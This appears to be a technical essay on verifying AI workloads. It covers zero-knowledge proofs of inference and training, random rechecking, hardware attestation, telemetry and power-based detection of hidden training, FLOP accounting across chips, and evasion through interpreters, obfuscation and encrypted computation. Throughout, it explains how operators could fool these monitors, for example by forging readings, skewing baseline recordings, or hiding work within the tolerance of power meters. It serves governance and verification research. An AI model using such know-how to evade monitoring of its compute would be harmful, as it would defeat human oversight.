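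Functions such as exponentials don't reduce to sums of products, so the prover shows that each input and output pair appears in a fixed table. The tables in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) have 65,536 entries each.

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. NanoZK hides the weights and intermediate results from whoever checks the proof, so a gate could confirm, without access to the weights, that an answer came from an approved model. NanoZK can also hide the prompt from the checker, but not from the operator, who needs it to run the model.

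### The cost of proving inference

Checking a proof takes little computation compared with producing one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes the prover's heavy computation partly to arithmetic. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems work with numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, not just the weights.

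In 2024, zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Two systems from November 2026 handle larger models much faster. Sable, by Solberg, covers models with about 30 billion parameters. FlashProve, from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, covers Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's main measurements.

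| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100 | Under 200 kB | Not stated | Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable (company's own figures) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second on one H100 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Not stated | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 | 134.8 MiB | 41–50 times | Solberg |
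| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 72–94 times | Help Net Security |

Sable's slowdown is relative to its own software for running the same model, while FlashProve's is relative to the GPU time that vLLM needs to process the same text on eight H100s. Progress on Maverick has been rapid, though. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

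That rate is an average over batches. Solberg says that FlashProve proves 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, which implies that a batch takes about 3.7 minutes. If a gate withheld each answer until its proof was ready, customers would wait that long. Checking a proof would take another 21 seconds on a single processor thread. An H100 produces a proof about every nine seconds on average, so the gate would need two or three threads for each H100 generating proofs.

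A slowdown of 72 to 94 times far exceeds the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept under regulation. To stay within 5 percent, the operator could prove only about one request in 1,400 to 1,900. Proving so few might still deter an operator from serving the wrong model to everyone, provided the operator had to commit to every answer before learning which ones the gate would select for proof.

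The gate would also have to require the operator to serve an integer-only version of the model from the start. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, and Solberg points out that its results can change with the kernel, the batch size and the order of additions. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the integer-only version, whose output can differ from the ordinary model's. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that FlashProve's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position.

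Converting the model to integers makes it somewhat worse. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. It scores 81.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 83.2 percent for the original.

The two systems also prove different things, though neither proves that an answer is harmless. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the rule for when to stop. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, checks one token of the reply by default, and assumes that the model always picks its most likely token. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits open models for now.

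The gate still depends on the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers wrote a slow checker in Lean and proved that it accepts only the statements their security theorem covers. A faster C++ checker has agreed with it on every test but has no such proof. Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not match exactly, so people have to compare them by hand. Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype, but one use it suggests is helping regulators who require companies to serve only approved models.

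### Proving training

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer commits to the data and the starting weights, then proves each forward pass, gradient calculation and weight update. The data and weights can stay secret, but the training procedure can't, because it is part of the statement the checker verifies. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this procedure is often a trade secret.

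The early systems for proving training were limited to small models. Garg and colleagues published the first practical ones in 2023, for logistic regression. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran one of these systems on a model with about 1,000 parameters. The commitment took an hour and the proof took 10 minutes. Kaizen (2024) took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years to prove.

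More recent work focuses on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights fixed. VeriLoRA proves one LoRA training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds on one A100. Xia and colleagues estimate that this is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 30-day run on the same hardware would take about 82 years. Proving a single step for a 7-billion-parameter model also allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover works through one layer at a time. VFT takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate.

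Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving a model's test score instead. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds of proving and less than half a second of checking. They added up measurements and estimates for separate operations to get these figures, using synthetic numbers instead of a real model's weights.

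A gate could use such a proof to enforce a minimum test score, with the limits that any test score has. The proof wouldn't help enforce a rule about how the developer trained the model, such as a cap on computation or a ban on certain data. ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, combines the two approaches. The developer proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data, and auditors can later ask for proven answers to questions about either. But proving the training with ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per step on a network with 3.5 million parameters.

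### Rechecking a random sample

The gate could instead repeat a small, random part of the work. Suppose the operator alters k operations and the gate rechecks each operation with probability s. The chance of catching at least one alteration is

*1 − (1 − s)^k*

If a verifier rechecks a random 0.1 percent of operations and the operator has altered 5,000, the chance of catching at least one alteration is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3 percent. The chance falls to 39 percent with 500 alterations and 0.1 percent with one. Sampling is therefore good at catching an operator who substitutes a cheaper model, since that changes almost every operation, but bad at enforcing the weight rule, which a single write can break.

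The operator must commit to the results of all operations before learning which ones the gate will recheck. Otherwise, the operator could do only those operations honestly and fake the rest. The gate also needs the inputs to each operation it repeats, so either somebody has to store them or the accelerator has to supply them on demand.

With the speed of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 computing units, the guarantee processor could repeat at most about 0.5 percent of the chip's work, and a sample of 0.1 percent would take about a fifth of its time. Matrix multiplication has a useful shortcut. To check that A·B = C, the processor can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

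*A·(B·r) = C·r*

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 1,400 times less arithmetic than multiplying A by B again. The processor could then check far more than 0.5 percent of the multiplications, if it could read the matrices fast enough.

Rounding complicates any such comparison. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that sum gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. An accelerator that adds numbers in a different order from the guarantee processor can therefore get a different answer even when it is working correctly. If the gate accepts small differences, an operator can hide small changes within the tolerance. If it requires identical bits, both chips must use the same order of operations and rounding rules. Integer models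 like Sable's avoid the problem.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses sampling to make cryptographic evidence faster to produce. The operator commits to all intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along random paths through the network so the checker can confirm that each follows from the one before. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds for a full proof. The evidence is larger, about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, and it exposes some weights and intermediate values. The random paths could also miss an alteration that affects only a few values.

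### Replaying a training run

Proof-of-learning applies sampling to training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data and settings used in each interval. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the saved weights. If there are 1,000 intervals and the developer faked 200 of them, replaying 10 at random gives about an 89 percent chance of picking at least one fake. Despite its name, the method produces no formal or cryptographic proof.

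A verifier may replay a fake interval and still fail to recognise it as fake. Repeating the same training rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Published attacks exploit this tolerance to construct a false history that passes the replay and takes less computation than honest training. For instance, if neighbouring checkpoints are close enough, almost any replay will land within the tolerance.

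Proof-of-training-data makes this harder. The developer hands over the training data and code as well as the checkpoints, and the verifier also tests whether the checkpoints fit the data. A model usually does better on examples it has just trained on, so a checkpoint that shows no such effect is suspicious. But a small amount of undisclosed data may leave too faint a trace to detect, even if it is enough to teach the model something dangerous.

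These methods remain unproven against a determined developer. Xia and colleagues describe proof-of-learning as having low overhead but providing only statistical evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes it in plans for checking how rival states use AI chips, with replays run on small clusters that both sides have physically secured. The paper lists detecting code and data designed to fool a replay among the unsolved problems. A gate could reasonably require a replay before renewing permission to train, but relying on that alone would be risky.

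### Evidence from inside the accelerator

Even a perfect proof that an answer came from the named model doesn't show what else the server was doing. The operator could answer customers on one of the server's eight accelerators and train a forbidden model on the other seven. The proof also doesn't show which machine computed the answer. Baker and colleagues therefore treat verifying that known data centres did no undeclared work as a separate task. This requires evidence from the hardware itself.

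One of their options is a hardware-backed workload certificate. Built-in security features, mainly secure boot and confidential computing, would ensure that a chip runs known system software. That software would record what the chip did, and a confidential analysis would compare the record with the developer's claims. Producing the certificate should take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because it doesn't require a mathematical proof of the chip's arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne describe an automated check inside trusted hardware as a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof because, like a zero-knowledge proof, it can reveal the verdict without revealing the model.

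In exchange, the certificate requires trust in the chip. A supplier could build in a backdoor, and an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could sign false records. Baker and colleagues propose looking for backdoors by scanning chips and comparing their layout with the published design, but they list doing this reliably as an open problem. Another open problem is working out from kernels and memory which model and data a job really used when the operator has tried to disguise them. They think certificates could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any approach they studied, but that states could probably circumvent certificates until researchers make substantial progress. Existing chips with weak security might need replacing.

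Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory*, a proposal presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, aims to remove the need to trust the accelerator's main chip. A small open-source "guarantee chiplet" would sit beneath the high-bandwidth memory stacks, where it could observe all traffic between them and the accelerator. It could attest to the instructions that passed through, snapshots of memory, or the results of rechecking randomly sampled computations and data transfers. Several leading accelerators use the same memory standard, so one design could work with many of them. The chiplet's position under the memory would also make tampering difficult.

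The chiplet suits the weight rule well, because every write to the weights in high-bandwidth memory would have to pass through it. It wouldn't have access to intermediate results that stayed inside the accelerator, and would have to recompute some of them from the inputs and outputs. People would still have to trust the chiplet's manufacturer, its secret keys and the software that interprets the traffic. The chiplet would also have to keep up with all the memory traffic in a space that already must carry away heat from the memory above it.

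## Detecting forbidden training and weight updates

Petrie's chiplet could observe any write to the weights in high-bandwidth memory. But an operator can change how a model behaves without such a write, for example by training a small addition to the model and storing it elsewhere. A gate that forbids training therefore needs a definition of training that covers such changes.

### What counts as a weight update

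A weight update is any learned change to a stored parameter that affects later outputs. A change is learned if the job uses data or a score to choose it. Loading a different model isn't an update in this sense, although the example server forbids that too.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI providers, describes inference as forward passes without backpropagation (the calculation of gradients) or parameter updates. The definition here doesn't mention gradients, because a job can train a model without them, for example by making random changes to the weights and keeping those that raise a test score. A job can also compute gradients and discard them, which leaves the model unchanged.

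Ordinary fine-tuning is the simplest case, since it overwrites the weights with better ones. In LoRA, the addition to the model consists of two small matrices beside each large one:

*output = W·x + B·(A·x)*

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical choice of 8 rows for A and 8 columns for B, those two matrices together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Training changes only A and B, so a rule that protects only W would permit it. The definition covers this training because A and B are stored parameters that affect later answers.

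The cache that a language model keeps while writing an answer does not normally count as an update. It holds intermediate results for the tokens already processed, which affect the next token but are not learned. If the operator deleted the cache and recomputed it from the same text and weights, the answer would be the same apart from rounding. A cache that the operator had adjusted with gradients to steer the model could not be recomputed this way, so it would count as an update.

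A model might also save notes in a text file and read them in a later conversation. The definition allows this because no parameters change. The stricter data-flow rule described earlier would forbid it, because under that rule previous prompts may not affect the current answer. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which rule to use.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect than other training because much of its computation is ordinary inference. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and a training step makes the successful ones more likely. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as generating it. Suppose the model makes eight attempts of equal length and trains on one. Generation then takes 8 units of computation and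 training takes 3, so 73 percent of the work is inference. The operator can also run generation and training on different accelerators. The ones that generate attempts would then look like servers answering customers, except that new weights would arrive from time to time.

### Locking and hashing the weights

In the most direct check, the gate hashes the weights after the host loads them. If the hash matches the approved one, the gate locks the memory that holds the weights so that the hardware blocks any further writes. When the job ends, the gate hashes the weights again to detect any changes that a fault or an attack caused despite the lock.

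This would stop fine-tuning that overwrites the original weights, and it would stop new weights from reaching the accelerators that generate attempts for reinforcement learning. It should also be quick, since an H100 can read 100 gigabytes from its memory in about 33 milliseconds, though calculating the hash might take longer.

The hash check misses learning that happens outside the weights it covers. The operator could train a copy of the model in scratch memory, or put a LoRA adapter there, and both hashes would still match. Clearing all memory except the weights after each answer would help, but the host could save the adapter and send it back with the next prompt. So the gate would also have to limit what the host may send, or admit only kernels that cannot apply an adapter.

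Without the lock, an operator could also get around hashing at the start and end by changing the weights, using the new model for a week, and restoring the originals just before the second hash. Checking at random times makes this much riskier for the operator.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper that many later proposals for monitoring AI chips build on. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the system takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random times and stores their hashes securely in the hardware. At an audit, the developer hands over full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how each snapshot led to the next. A developer who trained a forbidden model would either have to explain its weights or be unable to produce a matching snapshot.

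If a chip spends 1 percent of its time on forbidden training and erases the evidence afterward, 100 random snapshots have a 63 percent chance of catching it, and 300 have a 95 percent chance. A frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so even a few snapshots per chip would be hard to escape. But storing one snapshot of 100,000 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, would take 8 petabytes, so an auditor would probably snapshot only some of the chips.

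The snapshots also contain the developer's secrets and might take skilled engineers a long time to examine. Petrie and Aarne suggest storing the records locally and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or giving regulators access after a delay. Either arrangement makes the scheme better at deterring violations than at stopping them.

### Recognising training by its pattern

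A verifier can still measure what the chip does if nobody can inspect the memory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and built a classifier to distinguish training from other work.

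The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other workloads. Its accuracy averaged 92.2 percent on types of disguise that were new to it, but was much lower on a few of them.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent is high for a gate. If it applied to every 30-second window, an honest accelerator running inference around the clock would set off about 88 false alarms a day. Training also made up more than 60 percent of the runs in the experiment. Suppose that only one window in 1,000 contains forbidden training. The share of alarms that are correct is then

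*0.001 × 0.989 / (0.001 × 0.989 + 0.999 × 0.0306) ≈ 0.03*

so about 97 percent of the alarms would be false. The verifier can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but would then miss more training. Requiring several alarms in a row would also help, unless the same harmless job kept triggering them.

An operator who controls the chip's software could forge the chip's readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and secure boot for the monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what a verifier could learn from timing and memory behaviour when neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. It aims to estimate how heavily a GPU is used and doesn't propose a way to enforce a rule.

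An external sensor avoids forged readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

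The optimizer step was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does, so power draw dips briefly while the chip updates the weights. LoRA updates far fewer weights, so its dip is shorter and harder to detect. Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete optimizer step, but if a large run went more than five seconds between steps, some five-second windows would contain no dip.

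*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that tests for departures from permitted work, so it needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the GPU will do, the verifier records the supply current during that work, and software flags any current that doesn't match the declared work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

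The study reports one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor had no false alarms in the remaining 0.475 hours of inference, which is too short to establish a low rate. When no alarms occur in T hours, the 95 percent upper limit on the hourly rate is about 3/T, which here is 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day.

| Experiment | Measurement | Hardware | Result |
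|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip, once a second | Nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy across three types of work |
| Kimpson | Supply current, about 200,000 readings a second | One H200, one small model | All 188 hidden episodes caught; no false alarms in 0.475 hours of inference |

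An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor raised alarms almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that performed training steps but discarded the updates, so that nothing changed under the definition above. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but isn't proof of a violation. Using a gate that shut down the server at every alarm would mean treating each alarm as proof.

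The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. Inference has two stages, reading the prompt and generating the answer, which load the chip differently. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it, so that mistake would be obvious. It would be more dangerous if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording session. Kimpson used 340 windows of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training raised the threshold so far that the monitor completely missed one type of hidden training, with no false alarms to reveal the problem.

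Classifiers may also fail to transfer from one setup to another. Kimpson applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to the new recordings, which came from the same model of GPU. One labelled all prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4 percent of cases but missed every window of one hidden training run.

Large training runs also produce distinctive network traffic because the accelerators must keep combining their gradients. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs, compared with 43 percent for their hardest single-GPU case. A gate in the network card would be well placed to use this traffic. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the traffic isn't visible from outside the building because it stays on the cluster's internal network. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks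 for training rhythms in a whole data centre's power use, but tests this on simulated data.

Given these results, pattern recognition is useful for deciding which chips to inspect, but as the only basis for a gate it would stop too much legitimate work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the verifier keep old logs and rescan them whenever the classifier improves, so an operator who escapes detection today might still be caught later.

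### Counting FLOP across chips

Some rules limit the size of a training run instead of forbidding training. From 2023 until January 2025, for example, a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To enforce such a limit, a gate has to count the work of every chip that contributed to a model.

Petrie and Aarne's method assumes that the interlock beside each accelerator can count that accelerator's operations. When a job starts, each accelerator loses power long enough to erase its memory, and its interlock creates a new identity with a count of zero. From then on, whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches a log of every accelerator that could have influenced the data and how much work each had done. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own. For each source, it keeps the larger of the two counts:

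*new count for source s = max(own count for s, received count for s)*

The separate counts prevent the system from counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | One running total | A count for each source |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A has {A: 2,000} |
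| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000}, total 3,000 |

The true total is 3,000. With a single running total, A counts its own 2,000 operations twice because the total doesn't record that B's 3,000 already include them. Accelerators exchange data constantly during training, so this error would soon make the total meaningless.

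The log goes out before the data, so during a long transmission the accelerator might do more work that affects the data still to come. Petrie and Aarne propose that the sender add an allowance for this work to its count and stop the transmission if the work exceeds the allowance. Because receivers take the maximum instead of adding, the resulting error stays fixed across exchanges.

The method can overcount because it includes everything an accelerator has done since it started, whether or not that work helped train the model. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may also omit work that went into messages an accelerator never sends. In reinforcement learning, for example, an accelerator might generate eight attempts and pass on only the best. If it then went offline, the other accelerators' logs would not include the work it had done since its last message.

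A FLOP limit also does not protect the weights on the example server. At the H100's theoretical peak of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, the server's eight H100s would take about 200 years to reach a limit of 10^26 operations, so the operator could fine-tune the model many times without coming close. FLOP limits are meant for operators of much larger clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in just under six days.

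### Making chained runs wait

A developer can evade the limit by stopping at 10^26 FLOP, saving the weights, and loading them into a "new" job as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor vouch for incoming data. They also propose allowing large amounts of data into a job only after a long delay, which doesn't require anyone to inspect the data. The developer shows that the data is old enough by having an auditor confirm when the auditor first saw its hash, or by pointing to the hash in a public blockchain.

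With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs of 10^26 are enough, and they have only nine waits between them. For N runs that each take time t, with a delay of d between runs,

*total time = N × t + (N − 1) × d*

Ten runs would take 27 months plus the running time. The total would be 37 months if each run takes a month, or about 29 months on 100,000 H100s at their theoretical peak.

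The rule slows each chain of runs but doesn't leave the chips idle, because the developer can work on other models during the waits. It also delays honest developers, who would need an auditor to vouch for last week's news before they could train on it, or for their own saved weights before they could resume a crashed job in a new session.

Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data enter immediately but limit their running total. A limit too low to admit a whole model could still admit a LoRA adapter, which is much smaller than the model it modifies.

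Jobs that run at the same time could also combine their work by exchanging data. Delaying that data by a few seconds might be enough to stop them from training a model together, since training normally requires accelerators to exchange results quickly. The interlock could impose the delay by holding incoming data in a buffer.

### Accounting for all the capacity

Even a perfect count for one model doesn't rule out that the developer trained others. Petrie and colleagues want states to be able to show that a given set of devices has never been used to train a model above some limit. Compute accounting supports this claim by establishing what all the chips did. If the verified jobs leave too little capacity for a large training run, no such run took place on those chips.

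Suppose a data centre could have performed at most 10^27 operations in a given period, and auditors have verified jobs totalling 4 × 10^26. The remaining 6 × 10^26 would be enough for six forbidden runs of 10^26 each. But chips rarely reach their peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If the auditors can show that the verified jobs could not have run faster than 42 percent of peak speed, those jobs must have occupied at least 95 percent of the period. The chips could have performed at most about 5 × 10^25 operations in the remaining time, which is too few for a forbidden run. The argument fails if a hidden job can use the chips' circuits while the verified jobs wait for data.

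Baker and colleagues say that estimating the fastest a job could run is an open problem. The auditors also need evidence that the declared jobs ran, which they could get, for example, by rerunning a random sample. Otherwise, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a developer could claim that 80 percent of a data centre was serving customers when all of it was training one model.

Power meters seem a natural tool for this, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide from a perfect meter. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the savings on hidden work:

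*hidden operations ≤ (highest honest energy − lowest honest energy) / energy per hidden operation*

For NVIDIA's A100, the paper allows between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules for each declared 16-bit operation and as little as 0.51 for a hidden 8-bit one. Suppose the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty about its energy could then conceal

*0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 0.90*

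of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about the power the chip uses apart from computing adds about 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The hidden operations would also fit into the available time, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast and 58 percent of the time is free. In the worst case, then, the meter can't rule out more hidden operations than the chip could perform if it did nothing but 16-bit work.

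That is an upper limit, and no one has shown that an operator could reach it. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity while matching the total energy of an honest run. They reduced the upper limit to 5.9 percent by adding further restrictions, but this requires the verifier to rerun the declared work and monitor the chip's clock, which no verifier can currently do. The calculation also assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic examples they measured.

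If these figures held for the whole data centre in the earlier example, a meter that checked only the declared number format could miss more than 10^27 operations. With all the restrictions, it could miss about 6 × 10^25, which is less than one forbidden run would use. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their results extend from one chip to a data centre, where an operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

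Accounting covers only the chips that the auditors know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, and power use may not help much with it. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that load but couldn't tell from its size that it came from AI chips, and an operator who generated power on site could hide it from the company.

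## Emulation, interpreters and obfuscation

An operator can run a forbidden job without hidden chips if the gate has approved a program that can run it. An interpreter is a program that reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. A spreadsheet does this on a small scale when it evaluates a formula that a user typed in. Suppose the gate on the example server approves an interpreter, and the operator sends it a forbidden program as ordinary input. The chip then runs a computation that nobody approved, even though it executes only approved kernels with matching hashes and valid proofs.

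Turing showed in 1936 that one machine can imitate any other if it receives a description of that machine as input. A signed allowlist is badly exposed to this, because signing an interpreter in effect approves every program it can run. How much this matters in practice depends on how general the approved program is, what inputs it accepts and how much slower the forbidden job runs when emulated.

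### What an approved program can imitate

A dense network that performs a fixed number of steps can't imitate much, because it carries out the same multiplications whatever the prompt. A language model that writes long answers is more general, since a user can put a program in the prompt and ask for the result of every step. But this is very slow. A model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token performs about 34 billion FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. If each token advanced the hidden program by one operation, a program of 10^26 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^36 FLOP to run. That would occupy 100,000 H100s for roughly 540 million years at their theoretical peak, even if the model never made a mistake.

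At the other extreme, a gate might approve kernels one by one and let the host launch them in any order on any data. The host program then acts as the interpreter, with almost no overhead. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion FLOP, and reading the command that requests it takes a tiny fraction of that. PyTorch's eager mode already works much like this, and separate proofs about the kernels don't prevent the host from acting as an interpreter.

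Restricting inputs helps because the hidden program and its data have to get into the job. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most 15.6 bits, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens carries at most about 8 kilobytes. The LoRA adapter for one large matrix in the earlier example contains 65,536 numbers, which take up 131 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so the host could not send a saved adapter back with the next prompt. Longer prompts weaken this protection, since a limit of a million tokens admits about 2 megabytes.

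The slowdown depends on the interpreter. Necula and Lee's interpreted packet filters ran about ten times slower than the proven ones, partly because the interpreter also checked memory accesses. If the slowdown is a factor of s,

*operations used = s × operations in the hidden job*

At a hundredfold slowdown, a 10^26 FLOP run takes 10^28 operations. A gate that stopped every job at 10^26 operations would stop this one after 10^24 operations of useful work, if it counted integer as well as floating-point operations.

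A hundredfold slowdown matters much less for small jobs. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight H100s could in theory do that in 6 minutes, or in about 11 hours with the slowdown. Slow interpretation is therefore a serious obstacle to frontier training, but not to an operator who only wants to fine-tune away a model's safeguards.

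### Code that nobody can read

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. Ideally, someone with the code could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. They have since found ways to achieve a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. It ensures that when two programs of the same size give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The known constructions are far too slow for AI jobs, so for now they matter mainly because they show a limit on what inspection can guarantee.

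The limit applies to every inspector, including an AI system. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could review the kernel logs for attempts to camouflage a forbidden job, and be updated as AI improves. This might catch many disguises, but even a more capable reviewer could not undo strong obfuscation. Random tests wouldn't solve the problem either, since they would almost certainly miss a secret trigger.

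Obfuscation hides the purpose of an instruction, but the chip still has to execute it, so an obfuscated program that changes the weights must still write to them.

### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version works on single bits. The user picks a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, she adds a small even number and a multiple of 101:

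*1 becomes 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714*

*0 becomes 0 + 4 + 5 × 101 = 509*

A server that doesn't know the secret can add these to get 1,223, or multiply them to get 363,426. The user divides each result by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The remainders are 11 and 28, so the sum decrypts to 1 and the product to 0, which is correct.

Additions and multiplications of bits are enough to build any computation. But the remainders grow with every step, and the answer becomes unreliable once a remainder passes 101. Real schemes use far larger numbers and periodically refresh them through a compute-intensive procedure called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

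A server that has only encrypted data can't determine what the data contains, according to *HE-Guardrail* (2026). In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model's weights, the prompt's length and the running time are visible to the server, but the prompt and anything calculated from it are not. Encryption can also hide the code, according to ACM Queue. In principle, the server could run an interpreter on an encrypted program. An inspector would then learn little beyond the program's maximum size and running time.

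A guarantee processor without the secret key would also be unable to tell whether the encrypted numbers were a patient's genome or a model in training, though it could confirm that the accelerator had performed the declared arithmetic.

Encrypted computation is slow partly because it can't take shortcuts that would reveal the data. Kun (2024) explains that an encrypted program must compute every branch and then select the right result, and must run every loop for its maximum number of passes. A mixture-of-experts model that normally sends each token to two of its eight experts would have to run all eight.

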